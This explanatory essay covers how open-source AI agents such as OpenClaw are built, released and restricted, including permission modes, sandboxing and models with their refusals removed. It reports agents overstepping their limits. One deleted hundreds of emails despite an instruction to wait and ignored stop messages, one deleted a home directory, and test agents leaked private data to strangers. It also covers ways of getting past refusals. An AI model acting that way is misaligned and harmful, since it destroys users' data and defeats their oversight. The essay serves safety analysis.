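# How open-source developers build and release AI agents, and the risks that follow

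## What an open-source agent is and how it came to be run with few restrictions

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent using the same model can look for a file, run a program on it, read the output and choose its next action based on what it finds. Nearly all current agents use a language model, which takes in and produces text, so a second program, which developers call the harness, carries out the actions the model chooses. The harness also gives the model tools, memory and a schedule.

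An agent is open source when its developer releases the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People run it on their own computers and send it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. It can read their mail and files, run commands and control a browser. TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained* notes that it can do these things without human oversight.

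### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. The harness gathers text (standing instructions, a list of tools, the conversation so far) and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it returns a request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a request, or when it reaches a limit set in the harness.

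A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as a web search or a way to send email. The most general tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands, because it can be used to do almost anything on a computer, including install more tools. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory consists only of what the harness has saved to disk and pastes into a later prompt. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how much the harness can paste in.

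ppaolo, in *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, divides OpenClaw's work between two programs and a model. The Gateway is a server that connects to the messaging apps and passes each message on. The Agent Runtime runs the loop. The model supplies the choices, and it often sits on a company's servers far from the operator's machine.

Suppose an operator away from home sends a WhatsApp message asking how much free disk space their home computer has. The Gateway receives the message and identifies the session, or continuing conversation, it belongs to. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation page describes the next steps. The request joins a queue, because OpenClaw handles one run per session at a time so that two messages cannot corrupt each other's records. The runtime then assembles a prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills (folders of instructions for particular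 tasks) and some files from the agent's workspace. It sends this prompt to the model along with the message.

The model cannot read the disk directly, so it returns a request for the shell tool with the command `df -h`, which lists disk usage. The harness checks that the request has the right form, lets any plug-ins block it, and runs the command. The form check would catch a number where text belongs, but it does not assess whether the command is wise. The command runs with the same permissions as the operator's own user account, so a command to delete the operator's photographs would also run unless the settings blocked it. The harness sends the output back to the model, which produces a sentence with the figure in it. Because that sentence contains no tool request, the loop ends. OpenClaw sends the sentence to WhatsApp and keeps a record of the exchange on disk for next time.

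A question like this takes two calls to the model, but a harder job might take hundreds. OpenClaw's default settings allow a single attempt to run for 48 hours.

OpenClaw can also act when nobody has written to it, because it runs on a timer. According to its documentation page *Heartbeat*, the harness runs the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. It sends a fixed message telling the model to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. The harness discards that phrase so the operator doesn't get a needless message every half hour. If the checklist exists but is empty, the harness skips the run to save money. If there is no checklist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. By default, the harness sends nothing to the operator's chat apps after these timed runs,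 whatever the model did during them. The operator can also ask the agent to edit the checklist, in which case the agent writes part of its own future instructions.

theagentstack, in *OpenClaw Architecture*, argues that OpenClaw feels alive but is really "inputs + state + a loop". As a description of the mechanism this seems right. It matters less to somebody who gets an email from an agent at three in the morning, and it does not make the agent any easier to predict.

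### Code, model, developer and operator

OpenClaw's code is open source, but the model that drives a given copy may not be open. It may be one of Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models, which those companies run on their own servers and charge for by use. Other operators choose a model with open weights, such as one of DeepSeek's, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. An operator who pairs OpenClaw with Claude can rewrite any of OpenClaw's code but cannot change the model. Anthropic can also cut off that operator's access, which a model's developer cannot do to someone running downloaded weights on a machine at home.

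The operator is the person who runs a particular copy of an agent, and is often not its developer. A chatbot company runs one service for all its customers and can quickly change it for everyone. OpenClaw runs on local hardware, as TechTarget notes, so each user has a separate copy. Steinberger can publish a safer version, but he has no central service through which to impose it on existing copies. The requirements for running a copy are modest. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists a paid key for Anthropic's models, a phone with WhatsApp, a computer that stays on, one piece of supporting software and "basic comfort with the terminal".

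In its broad sense, "generative agent" means any agent that runs on a generative model, including OpenClaw. The narrow sense comes from *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town, gave them memories and daily plans, and observed how they interacted. Those characters did not have access to anyone's passwords. "Learning agent" is a separate term for an agent whose later behaviour changes with experience, through notes it stores, code it saves or updates to the model's weights. OpenClaw can learn through notes and saved instructions, but its model's weights stay the same.

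### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a name, a role and an objective, with up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT then called GPT-4 repeatedly, split the objective into smaller tasks, searched the web and saved files. It soon became the top trending project on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers publish their code. BabyAGI, a short script by the investor Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time and worked from a to-do list. The model did the first task, proposed new ones and reordered the list.

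Neither was good at finishing tasks. AutoGPT often repeated a subtask it had already done, sometimes endlessly, and each repetition cost money. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens (roughly 750 words) and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AutoGPT could "go off the rails" because of the model's finite context window.

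The most notorious use of AutoGPT was ChaosGPT. Somebody gave a copy of AutoGPT five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality, and let it run. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted some contemptuous tweets about humankind, and achieved nothing of note. It most likely failed because GPT-4 could not follow a long plan, which also kept other copies from completing market research. If so, the failure offers little reassurance, because somebody was willing to give an agent such goals within weeks of being able to, and a better model might have made more progress.

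OpenClaw began as a less ambitious project than AutoGPT. AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026) reports that Steinberger built it to help organise his digital life. According to Fortune (2026), he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "was annoyed that it didn't exist, so I just prompted it into existence". The prototype, a script that connected WhatsApp to Claude, took him an hour. The programmer Simon Willison traced the project's names through its version history, which opens on 24 November 2025 with "Warelay — WhatsApp Relay CLI". Later names included Clawdbot, which Steinberger dropped in late January 2026 after Anthropic complained that it sounded like Claude. The project was then called Moltbot for three days before it became OpenClaw.

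By then the project had attracted wide attention. AFP reported more than 150,000 GitHub stars on 2 February 2026, and by 2 March the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks (independent copies of the code). A star is a kind of bookmark, so star counts measure attention rather than use. Wiener Zeitung's *OpenClaw* noted in February that nobody knew how many people were running the software. OpenClaw's *Press* page, summarizing a June 2026 *Fast Company* profile, gives a figure of half a million systems. This is probably the best figure available, but the page doesn't explain how it was calculated.

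The basic design of agents had changed little since 2023. AutoGPT already had a loop, web access, files and a memory of sorts. OpenClaw added chat apps, skills and the heartbeat, which surely helped it spread, but the larger change was that models had become able to finish tasks. Steinberger's own account supports this. *Рік лобстера або як OpenClaw змінює майбутнє вже зараз*, a profile in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, describes months of daily experiments from April 2025 onwards. In one, he told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite one of his programs in a different programming language. It worked for six hours and left him one small thing to fix by hand. In another, he loaded all his WhatsApp conversations into GPT-4.1, which has a context window of a million tokens, compared with about 8,000 for the standard GPT-4 of 2023.

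According to the same profile, he sent the prototype a voice message without thinking while on a trip to Marrakesh. He had written no code to handle audio, and WhatsApp delivered the recording as a file with no extension to show what it was, but the agent answered within seconds.

Users soon had similar stories. Blick's *KI-Hummer Openclaw* recounts how one agent, on finding a restaurant's booking site full, downloaded speech software, telephoned the restaurant in a synthetic voice and got the table. The American developer AJ Stuyvenberg had his agent negotiate with eight car dealers while he sat in a meeting, and it got him a $4,200 discount on a Hyundai. These are anecdotes, and people whose agents did nothing useful had less reason to post about it. A proper test would put a 2025 model into AutoGPT's 2023 harness and count completed tasks. Still, these stories clearly differ in kind from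 those of 2023, and the difference matters for safety because a serious accident could start the same way as the restaurant call, with an agent getting around an obstacle by a method its operator had not foreseen.

### The norms of release and use

Four norms shape how developers release such agents: they release early, choose permissive defaults, design for wide access to the operator's data and accounts, and leave the risk with the operator. OpenClaw is a clear example of all four, but one project, even a large one, is not enough to establish how the rest of the field behaves.

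Open-source developers commonly release unfinished code because users find faults in it and send fixes. OpenClaw went public as a simple message relay and became an agent while people were already using it. The project kept releasing early after it stopped being a hobby. A post listed on OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page, "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", is about two releases of April 2026 whose version numbers put them five days apart. According to its summary, the direction of the changes was right, and the post explains what the project will now do differently. A faulty update is riskier in an agent than in a photo editor because the agent already holds its operator's passwords.

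The heartbeat is one permissive default, since an operator who changes nothing gets an agent that wakes itself all day and night. OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, was also still off by default in version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026. Steinberger has been fairly open about how such choices came about. Wiener Zeitung reports that he warned that development had relied on trust rather than security and that basic problems remained.

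The agent needs wide access to do its job. TechTarget quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that OpenClaw needs the operator's files, passwords, browser history and cookies to "function as designed." Blick quotes the technology writer Nate B. Jones as saying that operating system developers spent years building walls between programs, and that agents remove those walls by design because they need what is behind them to be useful. This seems to me a fair account of a general-purpose assistant.

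The argument for wide access is weaker for an operator who only wants calendar reminders, which the agent can provide without browser cookies. Wide access also makes prompt injection more harmful, in which the model follows instructions found in material it reads as if the operator had written them.

OpenClaw's developers have told operators that they run it at their own risk. Steinberger wrote to CNBC, in an email that TechTarget reproduces, that OpenClaw was a "hobby project that requires careful configuration to be secure" and was "not meant for non-technical users". Shadow, one of the project's maintainers, warned on the chat service Discord that "this is far too dangerous of a project" for anyone who cannot run a command line, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*. In a later talk that AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarises, Steinberger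 argued that a severity score alone cannot show whether attackers could exploit a flaw, because that depends on the permissions an operator has granted and on whether outsiders can reach the Gateway. As with most software, two people running the same version of OpenClaw can therefore face very different dangers without knowing it.

### Why developers accept the risk

People run open-source agents with few restrictions mainly because the agents are more useful that way. Early users called OpenClaw "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. An assistant that stops to ask before every step is little help to someone who is asleep or in a meeting.

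The project also advertises privacy and control. OpenClaw announced its final name with the slogan "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The privacy claim is only partly true. The agent's files stay on the operator's disk, but the company that runs the model receives whatever the harness puts into a prompt, unless the operator runs a model locally. The claim of control is stronger, because an operator can read the code, change any default and switch to another model, and has no subscription to cancel.

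Having few restrictions also leaves developers free to experiment. An earlier Fortune (2026) article quotes Steinberger as saying that he wanted to "explore what human-AI collaboration can be". He advised other developers to start "with a playful mindset", according to Longport's summary of an interview with OpenAI. The voice message in Marrakesh illustrates the benefit. A harness that accepted only the file types its author had thought of would have rejected that message, and nobody would have learned that the model could handle it.

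The warnings rely on operators having some technical skill, but the project has been working to attract people without it. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over OpenClaw. In the same post, he described his next mission as an agent "that even my mum can use". The OpenClaw website now offers a one-line installer that also sets up the supporting software, and phone apps released in June let users approve actions remotely. Shadow's test was whether a person could run a command line. The installer allows people to set up OpenClaw without passing that test, but they have to find the sandbox setting on their own.

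## Choosing the model that drives the agent

An operator can connect OpenClaw to almost any language model, and the choice determines who else can restrain the agent. The operator can rent a model from the company that made it, run an open-weight model, or run one that someone has altered to no longer refuse requests.

| Model | What restrains it | Who can remove the restraint | Money | Privacy | Ability |
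|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from its developer | Trained refusals, monitoring, account suspension | The developer | Payment by use or subscription | The developer receives every prompt | Highest |
| Open-weight, run locally | Trained refusals | Anyone who has the weights | Hardware and electricity | Prompts stay on the operator's machine | Months behind the best rented models |
| Open-weight, altered, run locally | Little or nothing in the model | Somebody already has | Hardware and electricity | Prompts stay on the operator's machine | Close to that of the original model |

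### What restrains each kind of model

A company such as Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. Because customers reach the model through the company's servers, the company can also watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and suspend accounts. An operator can sometimes get around a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, but the company can fix that weakness for every customer once it notices.

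In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights therefore gives up these safeguards for good. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often remove the refusals easily. Even intact refusals barely slowed AISI's testers, who got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's few refusals of hacking tasks by trying again.

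Many operators rent open-weight models from a hosting company, because the largest models need more computing power than a home computer has. The host can monitor and suspend its customers, but a suspended customer can use the same model through another host.

When a model has been altered to remove its refusals, the limits on the agent have to come from the harness or the machine it runs on. This puts the operator at risk as well as other people, because the altered model is presumably less likely than an ordinary one to decline a harmful instruction that arrives by prompt injection.

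Open-weight models can be much cheaper even when the operator rents them. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long hacking test using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model made less progress in the test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than either Opus model. The price difference grows with each run, and an agent's heartbeat alone can trigger 48 runs a day.

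### The case for running a model locally

Running the model locally makes most of OpenClaw's privacy claim true, because the prompts never leave the machine. But the operator's chat messages still travel through WhatsApp or Telegram.

Running a model locally also means that no company can change or retire it, which matters to an operator who has spent months adjusting an agent to one model's behavior. A developer who has the weights can retrain the model on data from the agent's past runs. Some safety research also requires the weights, including part of AISI's work.

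Defenders of open weights also argue that they help people resist attacks. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face's staff work with models every day, so their success is weak evidence that hospitals could defend themselves the same way.

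### Why Google and Anthropic restricted OpenClaw users

Google and Anthropic have both restricted OpenClaw's operators, but the reasons they gave had little to do with safety. In February 2026 Google cut off some paying subscribers to its coding tool, Antigravity, who had used their logins to power OpenClaw. Varun Mohan of Google said malicious use had badly degraded the service for others. In April Anthropic stopped letting its flat-rate Claude subscriptions cover OpenClaw and similar harnesses. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, said the company had not built its subscriptions for the way such tools use the model.

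Both complaints are about load, which was a problem largely because of pricing. A flat fee suits a customer who types for a few hours and then stops, but an agent can run all night. Anthropic's operators could keep using OpenClaw if they paid by use, which suggests the company had not judged the agent too dangerous to serve. Still, the episode shows how quickly a provider can cut off an agent.

### How long a provider's restriction lasts

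A provider can block a harmful use of its best model, but customers can get around the block once an equally capable model is available to download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how long that takes using an index that combines many tests of ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, so these figures don't show open models catching up in general.

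The lag appears to be longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A longer test involved a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, though, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months on its own hacking index, using the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, and it is too early to say that the gap is closing.

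Suppose a provider's newest model can break into a certain kind of network, and the provider blocks that use. On these figures, anyone could download a model of similar ability roughly four to seven months later, and no provider could block them from using it to break in. The restriction is still worth having if the people who run such networks use those months to secure their networks.

The estimate is least reliable after a sudden jump in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight hacking model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American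 models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking without refusing, so nobody would need to alter it for that purpose.

All these figures describe the largest open-weight models. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop is further behind, unless they rent a machine that can run a larger one.

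### Models with their refusals removed

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that one team did it to a large model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to spend even that, because others have already published thousands.

To count uncensored models, Sokhansanj wrote a script that searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", and then removed duplicates and models that do not generate text. This left 8,608 repositories. The total probably includes some models that still refuse requests, because the search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models made for fiction.

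The study also gave unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. The exact figures call for some caution, because an earlier version of the paper reported 74.1% for the altered models and Sokhansanj (2026) later published a two-page notice on the article. Even so, a change of about six percentage points would still leave a large difference between the two groups.

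A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates original altered models from copies. The company searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese and reviewed everything released by 15 prolific publishers. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results, and no human checked the sorting. The count found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. Because other people repackage these models under their own accounts, deleting an original does little to make it unavailable.

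Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one method alone, up from about 600 in 2024. That total probably includes copies. The three counts use different methods, so they cannot be read as a trend, but each is in the thousands.

None of them shows how many people use the models, or for what. 10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that use altered models and found 1,643. It classed 25% as openly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group. Some operators surely choose an altered model because refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as testing their own network. AISI's testers managed with unaltered models, so these operators may need altered ones less often than they think.

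### Whether a model that refuses in chat also refuses as an agent

To refuse a request, a model running as an agent has to say no and also avoid calling tools to carry it out, but AI companies have mostly trained and tested refusals in chat, where saying no is enough.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) gave models variants of 110 openly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and simulated tools to carry them out. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 8B refused 94%, so open weights do not necessarily mean weak refusals. For 76 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote a similar request that a model could answer in words alone. GPT-4o refused 73% of these requests and 50% of the matching tasks that required it to act, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95% and 89%. Some of the gap may come from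 the different wording. The models refused almost none of the harmless versions of the tasks, which is further reason to doubt that ordinary work often needs an altered model.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Most of the harmful requests used a known trick for getting round refusals. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models made none in 21% to 33%.

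Claude led mainly because it used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But the scoring was strict. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model was only gathering information before deciding what to do.

Sometimes a model refused in writing but still attempted the forbidden tool call. When its instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted such a call in 79% of the runs that ended in a written refusal. An operator who read only the chat would have thought the agent had declined.

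Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a similar test on five open-weight models, using 384 harmful requests in chat and with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because it used a tool for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions of the requests with tools also named the tools to use, which may have encouraged the models to act. None of the five is among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

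A developer can reduce the problem by putting a safety reminder in the harness's standing instructions. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a reminder cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. In some of their runs, Cartagena and Teixeira also placed a program between the model and its tools to block forbidden calls. The models attempted those calls about as often as before, but less private data appeared in their answers. The block does not depend on the model refusing, so a developer could use it even with an altered model.

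## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

The program that Cartagena and Teixeira placed between the models and their tools is one example of a limit set in the harness. OpenClaw's operators can also limit which accounts and files the agent can reach and which commands it can run, require human approval for certain actions, and run the agent in a sandbox. The harness enforces these limits in code, so they hold even when the model misunderstands its instructions. But very few of them are on by default.

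### Accounts and files

An agent can't delete or leak what it can't reach, so the accounts and files it can access limit the damage it can do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran their test agents on rented virtual machines instead of personal computers. An owner could grant an agent access to one service at a time, such as read-only access to a Google calendar.

An agent with wide file access can do serious damage even when nobody intends harm. Willison (2025) quoted Claude Code's explanation of how it had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three folders to remove and then, by mistake, `~/`, the user's entire home directory. OpenClaw's agents run similar commands with similar access.

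Reading files can also cause trouble. The project's early documentation page *Security* (2025) describes an incident from the agent's first day, when it was still called Clawd. A friendly tester asked it to run `find ~`, which lists everything in the home directory, and share the output, and it posted the whole list to a group chat. The list contained no file contents, but folder names can reveal a lot about what a person is working on.

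OpenClaw gives each agent a workspace, a folder for its own files, but the agent's file tools can reach outside it unless the operator restricts them, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. The documentation is inconsistent about one editing tool, `apply_patch`. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, from September 2026, lists it as confined to the workspace by default, while *Session permission modes* lists it as unconfined. Operators should probably check their own copy of OpenClaw rather than rely on either page.

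### Commands and approvals

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for shell commands. "Deny" blocks them all. "Allowlist" runs only the commands on a list and silently blocks the rest. "Ask" runs the listed commands and asks a human about any others. "Auto" has a language model review the others before asking a human. "Full" runs everything. The project recommends "auto" for coding agents.

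Version 2.0 added a simpler choice, which the operator makes for each session and which covers files as well as commands.

| Mode | Label in the app | Files the agent can use | Who reviews an unlisted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | Read only | Can read the session's folder | Nobody, because the harness blocks all commands |
| guarded | Ask me | Can read and change the session's folder | A human |
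| workspace | Auto-review | Can read and change the session's folder | A language model, which can allow it, refuse it or ask a human |
| full | Full access | All files | Nobody, because the harness runs all commands |

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that in a read-only session, the harness leaves out the editing tools instead of telling the model not to edit files. This applies to OpenClaw's own tools. If the operator runs another company's harness inside OpenClaw, such as Codex, that harness can keep its own tools.

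When a command needs approval, the harness pauses and shows it to the operator, who can allow it once, allow it always or refuse. Version 2.0 lets the operator answer from an Apple Watch as well as a phone. The approval covers that exact command. If the command runs a script and someone changes the script after approval, the harness refuses to run it. If the harness cannot reach anyone, it refuses by default, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

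These approvals cover only shell commands that run outside the sandbox, and an agent can do a lot of harm without running one. For example, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages to other conversations and through other chat apps. An approved command can also change any file it has access to, so approving a script without understanding it gives the operator little protection.

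The automatic reviewer saves the operator's attention but again relies partly on a model's judgment. It can allow a single command that it rates as low or medium risk. When it refuses, the harness passes the reason to the agent, which is supposed to find a safer way or ask the operator. After three refusals in a row, the harness asks a human.

### The sandbox

When the sandbox is on, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same computer. By default, the container has no network connection, and the agent cannot change the container's system files and works in a separate workspace instead of its real one. In such a container, Claude Code's mistaken command would have deleted only the container's home directory, which has little in it. An operator can also sandbox every session except the main one, so that the agent has full access in the operator's private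 chat but not in group chats.

The Gateway, which connects the agent to the chat apps, always stays outside the container. An operator can also let chosen commands run outside it. The project calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

The sandbox makes the agent less capable. Without a network connection it cannot install software, so the agent that downloaded speech software to telephone a restaurant would have failed at the first step. The standard container also lacks Node, a program that some skills need. Operators can relax these limits one at a time, but they have to know how, and many must first build the container image from the command line.

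A sandbox does little to protect accounts that the operator has deliberately connected. An agent connected to a mailbox can still delete the mail in it.

### What version 2.0 allows by default

OpenClaw's current documentation page, *Security*, claims that the software "ships with conservative defaults". On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. In groups, the agent responds only where the operator has allowed it, and usually only when someone mentions it by name.

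These defaults are sensible, but they only restrict who can reach the agent. The defaults for what it may do for those people are permissive. In May 2026, an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* called running commands without approval "YOLO mode" and named it as the default. Version 2.0 appears to have kept that default. A new session follows the general setting unless someone chooses a mode for it, and the September documentation describes a paired Mac that runs every command without asking as "expected behavior, not a bug". According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), the release notes for version 2.0, old sessions also kept their earlier settings after the upgrade.

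The sandbox is also off unless the operator enables it. *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy*, a blog post about the release, advises new users to turn it on in their first week.

An agent with full access can change OpenClaw's own settings without asking, for example by installing a plug-in, unless the operator has switched this ability off. A human must still approve any increase in the agent's permissions.

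The project justifies these choices by saying that it designed OpenClaw for one trusted operator. That person can already run any command on the computer, so asking them to approve each one adds no protection against them. OpenClaw (2026) also warns that if several people can message an agent, each can direct it to do anything it has permission to do. The project's reasoning is sound if the agent does what the operator meant, but the user who lost most of the contents of a Mac was also a trusted operator.

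ZeroClaw's *The security model* describes an agent similar to OpenClaw, but with a default setting called "supervised". In this setting, the harness runs low-risk actions, asks the operator about medium-risk ones and blocks high-risk ones. The operator can change the setting to read-only or full access. A new ZeroClaw user therefore meets interruptions and refusals that a new OpenClaw user does not, and has to change the setting to remove them.

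### Why operators turn approvals off

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and needs approval for each one. If its operator takes 10 seconds to read and answer each request, approvals take 50 minutes a day. Over 16 waking hours, the operator is interrupted about every three minutes, and the agent sits idle all night. If only 15 of the 300 actions are irreversible and the harness requests approval only for those, the operator spends two and a half minutes a day.

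The figures are invented, but they show why an operator who starts by requiring approval for everything is unlikely to keep doing so. The 50 minutes spent on approvals would also add less safety than it seems, because someone who has already approved 200 harmless commands that day will probably not read the next one closely.

Several developers have therefore tried to make their agents ask less often. Docker, whose containers OpenClaw uses for its sandbox, makes agent software that labels each action as safe, destructive or unknown. For example, listing the files in a folder is safe, and deleting a folder and its contents is destructive. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's "auto" mode, a model approves or denies each action. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that this mode had become the default.

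Both methods depend on sorting actions correctly, but whether an action is dangerous often depends on what happens next. A rule that allows all read-only commands would have allowed `find ~`, which changes nothing on the disk, but the agent caused harm when it posted the output.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but not to act until she approved. It began deleting anyway, and her messages telling it to stop had no effect. According to the Chinese tutorial site Datawhale, which credits TechCrunch, she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also records that OpenClaw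 deleted users' emails, though the summary is AI-generated and adds little detail.

Yue's instruction was apparently lost through compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. OpenClaw first prompts the model to save anything important to its memory files, but the model decides what is important. Once the instruction was gone, the model was working on a full inbox with no sign that it should wait.

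The most likely reason her stop messages failed is that the harness did not recognise them as orders to stop. OpenClaw cancels a run when the operator sends a message containing only a recognised stop phrase. Any other message goes to the model, and because OpenClaw handles one run per session at a time, the message may have to wait for the current run to finish. A test release numbered 24 February added many stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", and made the harness accept punctuation after them, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but if earlier versions missed such phrases, her messages may have queued behind the run she was trying to stop.

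Yue works in AI, so inexperience is a poor explanation for what happened. Her safeguard was an instruction in the conversation, which the model could lose during compaction. A limit in the harness would have survived, because compaction doesn't affect the harness. If she had given the agent read-only access to the mailbox, it could have suggested which emails to delete without being able to delete them. She would then have had to delete them herself, or grant more access after reading the list.

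### The "Agents of Chaos" test

Yue's case involved only her and her agent. Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when other people can also write to an agent. Four of their agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and access to a Discord server. Each could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in its workspace, including the files that held its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers, including Shapira, spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches.

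Many of these took no technical skill. The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the request did not look harmful. A tester said he was short of time and asked Ash for a list of recent emails in a particular format. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine emails.

The researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox that Jarvis managed for a fictional owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When a tester asked for the whole email instead, it sent everything, including the number.

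Ash also destroyed its own email setup. Shapira had sent it a made-up password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting email, so after some searching it offered to reset the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her twice to confirm, and she did. The reset wiped the email program's settings on Ash's machine, which had taken a long time to get working. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

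Ash did pause for approval here, but it asked Shapira, who was not its owner. Having the harness send approval requests to the owner's own app avoids this mistake, because the model does not choose who answers.

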